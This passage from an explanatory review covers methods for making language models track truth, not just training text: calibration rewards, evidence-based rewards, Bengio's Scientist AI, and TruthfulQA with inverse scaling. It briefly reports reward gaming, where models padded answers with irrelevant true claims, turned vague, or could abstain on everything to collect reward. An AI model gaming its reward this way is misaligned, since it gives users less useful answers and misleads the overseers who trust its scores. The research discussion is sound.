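| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the ordinary test, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

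The gains in accuracy with open rubrics are weaker evidence than they look. Abstaining earned nothing in that version, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers, which is a different method. The original check also raised scores when errors were penalised but the question did not mention the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Open rubrics can, however, show whether a model adjusts to the size of the penalty. The four models did not adjust enough. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better never to answer. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three-quarters of the attempted answers were right.

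The experiment changed the questions and the scoring but didn't train the models. It matters for training because developers use test scores to choose data and algorithms, and could use them as rewards. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model has to estimate how much an error would matter.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A user who sees only an answer or an abstention does not learn how confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer along with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewarded both:

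reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's actual chance of being right.

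This result depends on the penalty having an upper limit. With the logarithmic penalty used in pre-training, the average reward for an accurately stated confidence would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. So if a model has no answer that is more than about 65% likely to be right, it would score best by giving one that is certain to be wrong and assigning it zero confidence.

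Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. Rewarding only correctness produced 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37. Rewarding calibrated confidence as well reduced the error to 0.03, with 62.1% accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

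The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the model's confidence was still poorly calibrated. On six sets of questions unlike those used in training, its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness and 0.40 for the base model.

This reward also never favours abstaining, because p² is never below zero. A developer who wants the model to abstain can add a rule that withholds any answer with confidence below t. If the stated confidence is accurate, the developer can change t for different uses without retraining the model.

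Training of this kind may require relatively few known answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) first trained add-ons for three models to predict how often a model's answers to the same question would agree with one another, which required no answer key. Agreement was closely related to accuracy but overstated the probability that an answer was right. Correcting for this with 1,000 questions with known answers achieved about 98% of the performance obtained with more than 560,000.

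Like the fitted curves described earlier, the correction reflects only the average reliability of similar answers. In the running example, if answers with the same level of agreement are right half the time, the add-on might learn to report a confidence of 0.50 in yes, but it would have no more information about which answer is correct.

### Rewards based on retrieved evidence

An answer key works for checking a date or a name, but a biography can contain dozens of claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) checked long answers against web pages. They took prompts from real conversations between people and OpenAI's models and collected up to ten pages for each. During training, Qwen3-8B wrote a response, a search program found the most relevant passages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the response contradicted them. The response received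 a reward of 1 if the larger model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. A separate penalty discouraged large changes from the model's original behaviour.

The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On two sets of short factual questions, the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly because the model learned to abstain. On one of these sets, PopQA, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, almost the same as the 20.2% before training, so it had learned when to answer but apparently not many new facts.

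Training on demonstrations reduced false claims much less. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most accurate of its eight responses to each prompt, the share of false claims fell only to 60.9%.

An abstention doesn't contradict any web page, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. In the scoring system described earlier, t is 1, and a model trained only to maximize the reward could abstain on everything without losing any. The penalty for drifting discourages this. When the researchers made it too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

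When the reward was the percentage of claims that the pages supported, the model also learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to prefer vague generalities. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9.

The all-or-nothing reward also doesn't penalize a false detail that no retrieved page mentions, because no page contradicts it. If none of the pages gives a woman's birthday, a response that invents one can still earn the full reward. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than three pages, which makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

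### Whether a reward is only more text

People write answer keys, and other people or models apply them. One could therefore object that these rewards only replace fidelity to a large collection of text with fidelity to a smaller one.

In the running example, a test writer who looked up the question might find the popular article and enter yes in the answer key. A reward for correctness would then push the model's probability of yes from 0.70 towards 1, and a reward for accurate confidence would teach the model to report near certainty. The training documents showed that writers disagreed, and training on a wrong answer key would remove that information.

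Ratings can be worse, because a rater may never look up the answer. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded Qwen3-8B for the overall quality of its responses, as judged by another language model, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Rewards based on retrieved pages depend on which pages the search finds. If the search picked eight of the 100 documents at random, both answers would appear among them about 95% of the time. Either answer would then contradict at least one of the eight, so the model would do best to abstain or report the disagreement. If the search returned only copies of the popular article, the model would be rewarded for answering yes. Chen and colleagues call their reward a proxy for factual correctness.

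Even with a correct answer key, someone or something has to grade the answers. A language model graded the SimpleQA answers in the experiment on open rubrics, and another graded the answers used to train the add-ons. According to Kalai and colleagues, language models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

The objection is right that an answer key cannot correct a model on questions the key gets wrong. But answer keys with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in what they teach. Suppose the training text consistently gives one answer to each of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those answers are wrong, all popular misconceptions. An answer key with 20 errors scattered at random would correct about 49 of the 50. A key whose 20 errors were all among those misconceptions would correct only 30, though both keys are 98% accurate. A test writer who consults original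 records can therefore add information that most of the training text lacks, even though the answer key is also text.

Computation can score a model's answers without relying on anyone's beliefs. A program that multiplies 347 by 28 gets 9,716 even if every web page gives another number, and a proof checker can reject an argument that appears in every textbook. The training program still receives the score as data, but arithmetic or logic determines it. The mathematics rewards that Damani and colleagues used are an intermediate case, because a program compared the model's answers with recorded solutions that anybody could recalculate. Their model trained on mathematics also became better calibrated on trivia and other factual questions, so some of the benefit can extend to questions that computation cannot settle.

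The objection doesn't apply to observation either, for the same reason, but observation is usually slower and more expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical research with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a proposed solution almost for free. Systems in those fields can therefore generate and score huge numbers of candidates, and they have improved bounds on problems that were open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and their results are noisy and only partly informative. Forecasts can also be checked by observation, but only after the event.

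Both kinds of check have limits. A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail on other inputs. Nobody can repeat a railway's closure in 1964 to confirm the date, and for many historical questions the only evidence is what people wrote or left behind. Rewards for such questions have to rely on testimony, so making a model more accurate on them requires a better way of weighing that testimony.

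### Treating statements as evidence

Bengio and colleagues propose a system, the Scientist AI, that they call an honest predictor. Its pre-training would include this weighing. Preparing and training the system would take three steps.

*Relabelling the sources.* A program would convert every source into records that are true as worded. It would label a record as a factual observation only if it contained a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. It would label almost everything else as a communication act, with its author, place of publication and date. For example, it would replace the sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upwards" with a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

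Whenever a source asserts a claim, the training procedure would have to include "this claim is true" among the possible causes of the assertion. This is a hidden variable because the data do not give its value. A second trained component, the Explainer, would propose other causes, such as an author's motives or copying from an earlier source.

The predictor would learn to assign probabilities to statements, including hidden ones. Its training objective would have a single minimum, where every probability equals the posterior given the data. Explanations would be more probable if they made the whole set of records more likely, and the prior would favour simpler explanations.

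Bengio and colleagues also rule out any training reward that depends on the effects of giving an answer, such as the rewards for pleasing users or raters that many assistants receive during post-training.

A user of the finished system could ask whether a claim is true or whether a particular source would assert it, and would word the two questions differently. An ordinary base model receives only text to continue, and that text may not show which question the user means.

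Relabelling would change the question that training teaches the model to answer. It would add little information about the world, since the original documents often include their authors and dates. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system could in principle still predict the next word of a document as well as an ordinary language model, but they have not tested this.

### The 100 documents as records

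In the running example, the data would contain 100 communication acts, 70 for yes and 30 for no. The hidden variables would include whether the true answer is yes and whether the 70 authors all copied the same article.

If each independent source has a 60% chance of being right, as in the first version of the example, a reader should be almost certain of yes when all 100 authors worked independently and almost certain of no when the 70 copied a single article. The probability of yes is therefore almost exactly the probability that the authors were independent. If the complete evidence, including shared paragraphs and publication dates, made copying 90% likely, the system should give

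P(yes) ≈ 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10

The same system could give a probability of 0.70 that the next web page on the subject will answer yes. Both probabilities would be reasonable, because one is about the correct answer and the other is about what people write.

The design would not guarantee the true answer. If the copied pages had no dates, links or shared wording, the system might remain almost certain that the answer is yes.

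### Objections to the design

Some claims may be neither true nor false, so one objection is that the relabelling program would have to decide whether moral statements, for example, can be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the program could record "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said, which is a fact whatever one thinks about morality. This gives the program a way to store the claim, but does not settle how to answer a user who asks whether torture is wrong. The researchers limit their argument about accuracy to claims with a definite truth value and do not promise that the system would discover moral truths if there are any.

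Subjects where nearly all the evidence is testimony pose a more serious difficulty. In politics or history, the system would have many records of what people claimed and few direct observations. It might learn to use "this claim is true" to mean "people generally accept this claim". It would then resemble the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, whose answers reflect what people would conclude instead of what happened.

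Bengio and colleagues reply that the same hidden variable would have to help explain paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements from many authors, not just predict a single sentence. They argue that one fact behind all these statements is a more compact explanation than a separate account of each, and that training on scientific data would help teach the system what "true" means. They describe these as premises that still need testing.

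Existing evidence gives limited support to the argument from compactness. Krestnikov's small models did not generally favour true answers over a consistent false rule. This suggests that compactness alone may not be enough to separate the facts from a widespread and consistent error. The results don't refute the design, because those models were trained on ordinary text without hidden variables.

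The proposed tests would ask about the same claim in several ways, for example as a fact and as something a person said, or in different languages. The system should distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone said it, and should treat the claim the same way in every language. These tests could expose a system that confuses truth with testimony or depends on particular wording. But a system that tracked popular belief could pass many of them, because people who share a misconception state it consistently in different languages. The tests would therefore need to include claims on which popular belief is known to be wrong.

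A third objection is that the posterior may itself be wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and argue that, with enough computation, the system would rarely be certain of something when the correctly calculated posterior was not. That does not help when the posterior itself is nearly certain of a falsehood. If the system wrongly assumed that all 100 authors were independent, a direct measurement would barely change the posterior. A measurement that is right 99% of the time and indicates "no" would reduce the odds in favour of "yes" from 11 million to one to about 112,000 to one. Making "no" the more probable answer would take four independent measurements of this quality.

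The argument for accuracy also assumes that a growing dataset will eventually contain everything observation can reveal about the causes of events. This is doubtful for a dataset made mostly of writing, because people leave so much unrecorded.

The relabelling program could also make errors. If it recorded the popular article in the running example as a proven fact, the system would treat "yes" as certain. The objection to answer keys would then apply to deciding what counts as a factual observation. Bengio and colleagues would label sources as communication acts by default, check the data for suspicious observations, and have the system express more uncertainty or abstain where such errors are possible. These precautions reduce the consequences of a mistake, but somebody still has to decide which measurements and proofs to trust.

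### From proposal to working system

The July 2026 paper states what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Converting a novel, a court transcript or a sarcastic forum post into accurate records would require much interpretation. If developers used an existing language model to do this, its misinterpretations could enter the new data.

Bengio and colleagues want their system to learn only from relabelled data, so they do not intend to start from a pre-trained language model. They suggest that researchers could gather early evidence by training an existing model further on such data. An improvement would be informative, but the model would still have learned first from ordinary text.

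Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. The announcement included no results. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They are meant to start as monitors that estimate whether another AI system's actions would cause harm and block those that seem too risky.

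## Tests built on common misconceptions and on counts of the training text

To test whether a model follows its training text or the facts, a tester needs questions on which the two differ, and must know both the correct answer and the share of the training text that gives each answer. Ordinary quizzes contain few such questions. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions, and for 95 of them the correct answer is also the most common one in the training text. A model that always gives the most common answer scores 95, and a model that always gives the true answer scores 100, a difference that a handful of unrelated mistakes would hide. If the most common answer to all 100 questions were false, the same two models would score 0 and 100.

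### The design of TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built the first test of this kind, TruthfulQA, in 2021. They distinguished two causes of false answers. One is a poor fit to the training text. When they asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Nothing in the training text makes 14,812 likely, so a model that fits the text better should make fewer errors like this. The other cause is the training text itself, which makes some false answers likely. A better fit should make these answers, called imitative falsehoods, more common. Larger models generally fit text better, so Lin and colleagues expected them to do worse on questions that invite imitative falsehoods, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

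The TruthfulQA benchmark, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, contains 817 questions about common misconceptions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. Each question has true and false reference answers and a source, such as a Wikipedia page.

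The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Human evaluators judged 58% of its answers true. With a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, the same model gave true answers only 12.5% of the time. A single human participant scored 94% on 250 of the questions, but had internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, so that figure doesn't measure what people know from memory.

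The table shows how GPT-3's answers changed with its size under the standard prompt. An answer that states nothing false counts as true, even if it isn't informative.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

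The larger versions were less truthful, as predicted, but the last two columns suggest that much of the decline occurred because the small versions avoided falsehoods largely by failing to answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Among informative answers alone, between 19% and 22% were true at every size.

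A multiple-choice version compares the probabilities a model gives to the true and false reference answers. It gives better evidence of inverse scaling, because a model can't raise its score with an irrelevant answer. Larger models did worse on this version too. In the GPT-Neo/J family, a model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than one with 125 million.

Choosing questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong also lowered that model's score. On the 380 questions that the researchers had not tested on it, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest version to 0.258 for the second largest, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. Without the filtering, the largest version still scored lower than the smallest, but no longer lower than the second largest.

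### Whether the errors were imitative

A model might also fail these questions because their wording is unusual. Lin and colleagues ran two experiments to check this. In the first, they changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary question of the same form. Replacing the mirror with a dinner plate would be a change of this kind. Larger models did better on these control questions in every model family. In the second experiment, they paraphrased the original questions. Scores changed little, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than smaller ones. The GPT-Neo/J results are useful separate evidence because the researchers had not used those models to select questions.

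These checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the questions might exploit some weakness related to meaning instead. The checks do not show that the false answers were common in the training text, because Lin and colleagues did not count them there. TruthfulQA therefore meets only half of the requirement for separating truth from fidelity to the training text. It has an answer key, but it assumes the false answers' share of the text instead of measuring it.

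### What happened to inverse scaling

The trend soon began to reverse in newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Lin and colleagues added results for these models, and their multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes. The improvement was so slow that, on a straight-line projection, an OpenAI model with 10²⁰ parameters would have scored only 48%. Anthropic's models improved with size after they were trained to respond as if given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, they became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had.

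Researchers then ran a public contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 entries and classifies TruthfulQA as a case of "unwanted imitation". Only one winning task was of this type. In it, models judged whether arguments like this one are valid: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The argument is valid, but people often get this kind of reasoning wrong, and larger models may have learned to make the same mistake. Small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%. However, the correct answer was always "yes", so some of the drop could come from a change in which answer the models favoured by default.

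Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, one of which was much larger than any in the contest. On the task about John's pets, accuracy was 100% at 1 billion parameters, 0% at 8 billion, 58% at 62 billion and 76% at 540 billion. Six of the 11 tasks had this U shape, and Wei and colleagues cite TruthfulQA as an earlier example. They speculate that medium-sized models have learned to do an easier task, such as reproducing common human errors, while the largest can ignore that task and do the intended one. When the prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning, models of every size scored above 99% on the pet task.

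By 2024, TruthfulQA scores were rising with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 0.81 between chat models' multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA and their results on general tests. The correlation was 0.70 for base models, which have had no training to avoid falsehoods.

The test's creators accepted in 2025 that inverse scaling no longer held, even for base models. Their forum post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to human performance on a new two-choice version of the test. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training produced much of the improvement. The post leaves open whether larger base models are also more truthful when they write their own answers without examples to follow.

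Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much computation it takes to correct these errors. Canale trained base models from the Qwen2.5 family to choose the true answer in some categories of TruthfulQA question, then tested them on other categories, aiming to reduce false choices to 10%. The computation required was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05. By this estimate, the model with 72 billion parameters needed about 0.8 times as much computation as the one with 0.5 billion, although it was 144 times as large. If its size had made it learn misconceptions more firmly, it should have needed much more. But the computation required rose faster among the larger models, and the advantage of size was much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's initial error rate.

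Larger models have therefore not become steadily less truthful, although a simple form of the prediction implies that they would. They may still be following the text, because how often the text repeats a misconception depends on the context. A writer who begins "Contrary to popular belief" will almost always deny a misconception. A model that is better at predicting text is also better at recognising such contexts, and may recognise that a quiz question calls for the correct answer. McKenzie and colleagues consider trends in imitation hard to predict because models could learn when to rely less on what is common in the training text, or could reproduce it more and more strongly.

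### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A model can also score well on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without knowing which answers are true. Several false options often paraphrase each other, so the model can rule them out without reading the question. A newer version offers only two answers per question to prevent this. Nearly all models scored higher on the newer version, which suggests that they had gained little from the shortcut.

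The new version has a shortcut of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including length, number of negative words and amount of hedging. Even without the questions, it distinguished true from false answers 68.9% of the time. Negative words helped most, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Another team's small language model, trained on the answers alone, reached 83%.

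To see how much such cues matter, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer contained the denials and hedges and the true answer was a plain positive statement. A classifier based on the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B got only 26.7% of these right after training on the full set of TruthfulQA pairs, and 45.0% after training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs. The cleaned set left out many of the pairs in which style most strongly indicated the true answer. On naturally written pairs, the classifier's accuracy was about the same after either kind of training. Because these classifiers were trained on pairs from the test, the results do not show how much ordinary models rely on style when they answer. The cleaned set ranked 14 open models in much the same order as the full one.

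Leaked test questions are a more basic problem for separating the two targets. An automated audit in *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. If a model was trained on a web page that gives a question word for word, followed by the correct answer, it can answer correctly by matching the text, so the question no longer distinguishes fidelity to the text from truth. Removing leaked questions did not change the models' ranking in the audit, but the ranking would also stay the same if leaks had raised every model's score equally.

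Lin and colleagues had people judge models' answers to TruthfulQA, and trained a version of GPT-3 as a cheaper substitute that agreed with human judgements 90–96% of the time. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this judge is now deprecated, so newer scores may depend on a different one, which weakens comparisons over time. Public rankings are also a poor guide to the best models. Namjoo and colleagues report that in May 2026 the highest TruthfulQA score on the llm-stats leaderboard was 66.9%, for an open model with just 8 billion parameters. Developers of the leading models have probably stopped reporting their TruthfulQA scores there.

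TruthfulQA can still expose a model that repeats well-known misconceptions. A high score is much harder to interpret, because it could come from knowledge of the facts, a habit of denying things, or training pages that contain the answers.

### Asking what people say and what is true

The share of people who believe a misconception may not match the share of the training text that repeats it. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements that psychologists regard as myths, such as "We only use 10% of our brains". People had accepted 63% of the statements in one set of human results and 51% in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8%, a Llama 3.3 model 22% and GPT-4o 24%.

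The models clearly did not reproduce those people's beliefs, but they may still have reproduced the training text. People who believe a myth may never write about it, while psychologists and journalists publish articles debunking it. This is another form of reporting bias. Koopman and Zuccon point out that the models might have learned from more text against the myths than for them, and that most developers don't release the data needed to check.

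A tester can instead ask the model separately what people believe and what is true, for example "What do most people say happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" and "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" A model that answers "arthritis" to the first question and "nothing in particular" to the second can distinguish the popular answer from the true one. A model that answers "arthritis" to both may not know the facts, or it may be reporting popular belief both times. If a model tested on 100 misconceptions gives the popular answer 90 times to the first question and 20 times to the second, the gap of 70 measures how well it separates popular belief from truth.

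*Belief in the Machine* (2024) comes close to this design. It tested models on statements about what a person believes and statements about what is true. Models were fairly willing to accept that someone called James held a false belief when the prompt said he did, but when the user wrote "I believe that" before a false statement, they often corrected the statement instead of confirming that the user believed it. However, the prompts state who believes what, so a model can answer without having learned what most people think.

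Koopman and Zuccon asked models to write a passage in favour of each myth, then put that passage in the prompt and asked whether the myth was true. Acceptance of the myths rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. With passages the models had written against the myths, acceptance was 8% for GPT-4o and zero for the others. The models could therefore argue for and against the myths, and the context strongly affected which answer most of them gave.

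Passing a test of paired prompts would still not prove that a model follows the facts. The phrase "most people say" often introduces a misconception, and articles that ask what really happens often debunk one, so a model that matched its training text could answer both prompts correctly. A tester could reduce this problem by including popular beliefs that are true, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. A model that used the wording as a cue would tend to deny such beliefs when asked for the truth. Adding misconceptions that few documents debunk would make the test even more demanding.

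### Counting answers in open training text

Some developers publish their training text, so a tester can measure the text share directly. One example is Dolma, the collection released with the OLMo models. Researchers have used it mainly to study how often a model encounters something. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted how often facts appear in Dolma and tested recall in 12 languages at ten points during training. Models recalled frequent facts correctly more often than rare ones, a pattern that appeared after roughly 30,000 training steps and then grew stronger. They also recalled many rare facts correctly, mainly by transferring what they had learned in another language.

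*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often people, places and other things appear in Dolma with the answers of two OLMo models. It also tested a Llama model and a Qwen model, but Dolma is only a stand-in for their training text, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the two overlap. The paper attributes differences in how models handle logically equivalent facts to how often the things involved appear in the text.

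The relationship between frequency and accuracy is partly causal. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models answer a question more accurately when the training text contains more documents related to it, and that removing those documents before training lowers accuracy.

These findings do not show whether a model learns what people write or what is true, because in either case a fact that appears in 10,000 documents is easier to learn than one that appears in ten. To test fidelity to the text, researchers need to count the documents that give each competing answer, including the false ones.

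Such counts are hard to obtain. A search for pages containing "knuckles" and "arthritis" finds articles that assert the link as well as articles that deny it. If 60 of 100 such pages deny it, the text share of the misconception is 0.40, not 1. The tester also has to recognise paraphrases, decide whether to count jokes, and allow for any sources the developers repeated during training.

### Separating text share from truth

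With both counts and an answer key, a tester could estimate how far each target accounts for a model's answers. Suppose the tester picks one possible answer to each of many questions and records three numbers: the answer's text share s, its truth t (1 if true and 0 if false), and the probability m that a base model gives it. Linear regression then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit

m = a + b × s + c × t

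A model that matches the text has b = 1 and c = 0, while one that is always certain of the true answer has b = 0 and c = 1. The table gives the probabilities for these two models and for a third whose answers depend on both targets.

| Answer | Text share | Matches the text | Follows the facts | Depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Common and false | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 |
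| Uncommon and true | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Uncommon and false | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |

In the last column, true and false answers with the same text share differ by 0.94 − 0.54, so c is 0.40. Common and uncommon true answers differ by 0.94 − 0.58, or 0.36, and their text shares differ by 0.60, so b is 0.36 / 0.60, or 0.60.

The value of c remains useful for assistants, even though they tend to put most of their probability on one answer. An assistant that always gave the most common answer would have an m of 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the others. The slope b would be 1.67, but c would still be zero.

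Regression also shows exactly why an ordinary quiz is uninformative. If the correlation between s and t is r, the variance of the estimates of b and c is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if s and t were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.95 the factor is about 10, so the tester needs about ten times as many questions for the same precision. If the common answers were always true and the uncommon ones always false, only the first and last rows of the table would remain, and the tester could not estimate b and c separately with any number of questions.

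#### The quality of sources

A positive c does not prove that a model follows the facts, because models don't give every document equal weight. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted each other. The models learned faster from formal texts and texts with fewer spelling errors, and favoured the claims in them. Larger models showed a stronger preference. The researchers found that the preference came from agreement with the majority of the data. They could create or erase such preferences by changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the rest.

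Formal sources are probably right more often than informal ones, and that would distort the regression. Consider a true claim that 50 of 100 documents support, 40 of them formal, while only ten of the 50 that deny it are formal. A model that gives formal documents three times the weight of others would assign the claim a probability of

(40 × 3 + 10) / (40 × 3 + 10 + 10 × 3 + 40) = 130/200 = 0.65

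A false claim with the opposite pattern would get a probability of 0.35. The text share is 0.50 in both cases, so the regression would estimate c as 0.30, even though the model has only matched a weighted version of the text.

One remedy is to add the share of formal documents that support each claim as another variable, but some bias could remain because the tester may not know every feature that affects a document's weight. Krestnikov avoided the problem in the artificial mathematics texts described earlier by giving correct and incorrect solutions the same frequency and format.

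Weighting sources by quality is also a sensible way to find the truth. The model's reason for preferring formal documents matters when those documents are wrong, as when several textbooks repeat an old mistake that a later measurement has corrected. A model that merely favours formal writing would give the textbooks' answer. Claims that formal documents get wrong are therefore the most useful to include in the regression, though they are among the hardest to find.

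### Whether the answer key is only expert text

The earlier objection that answer keys are only more text applies to tests as well as rewards. TruthfulQA's sources include Wikipedia, the Cleveland Clinic and *National Geographic*, and a model that reproduced these sources perfectly would get full marks.

Errors in an answer key matter more when the difference being measured is small. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 of their questions, and the researcher disagreed with the key on 7%. They also marked 6% of the answers from the participant who set the human baseline as false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were mistakes by the researcher or the participant. Errors at this rate could not account for the gap between 20% and 94%, but they could easily change the order of two models that scored 93% and 95%.

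Errors in the answer key also matter more if they match the experts' text. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and in 60 of them the popular answer is true but the experts, and therefore the key, treat it as a misconception. A model that always gives the true answer scores 940, while a model that reproduces the experts' answers scores 1,000. Random errors in the key would lower both scores by about the same amount.

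A faulty answer key can produce inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues observe that if someone switched the labels on a set of simple true-or-false questions, larger models would almost certainly score worse because they would know more of the real answers. They therefore had contractors with internet access check a sample from every winning task, and the contractors' agreement with the key was at least 98%.

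As with rewards, the objection is weak when observation or calculation can settle the answer, and much stronger when the answer key depends on a judgement. Koopman and Zuccon's list of myths includes the statement that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause them harm, which many reasonable people would accept in at least some cases. A model's answer of "true" may differ from that of the psychologists who compiled the list without being wrong.

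## Tests where the training text is known or cannot contain the answer

A high score on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because the test's questions and answers may have been in the model's training text. Testers can rule this out by asking about events that happened after the text was collected, or questions that nobody had answered by then. They can also write some of the training documents themselves, so they know exactly what those documents claim and whether the claims are true.

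### Models that stop at a past date

Developers can train a model only on text written before a chosen date, then ask it about later events and discoveries. The answers are known today but should not appear in the training text. If the model gets one right, it inferred the answer, guessed, or learned it from a later document included by mistake.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1913 can fully remove its knowledge of later events, just as a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the Second World War. They therefore trained their own models, Ranke-4B, from scratch. These have 4 billion parameters, and their training text ends at dates ranging from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish text from before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies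 the method to classical Chinese.

Two larger models were trained on English text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

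Both teams measured their models' surprisal on short descriptions of historical events, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a description, divided by the description's length in bytes. At 1 bit per byte, a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Talkie's average surprisal on nearly 5,000 events rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for three date-limited models, while a modern Llama model's surprisal stayed nearly flat. The modern model serves as a control, because descriptions of recent events could be harder to predict for other reasons.

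Every event on these lists happened, so the rise shows that true statements can be improbable under a text distribution, even when the model has had no chance to learn anything false about them.

#### Later text that slips in

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936, and it had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library had dated by the year each series began.

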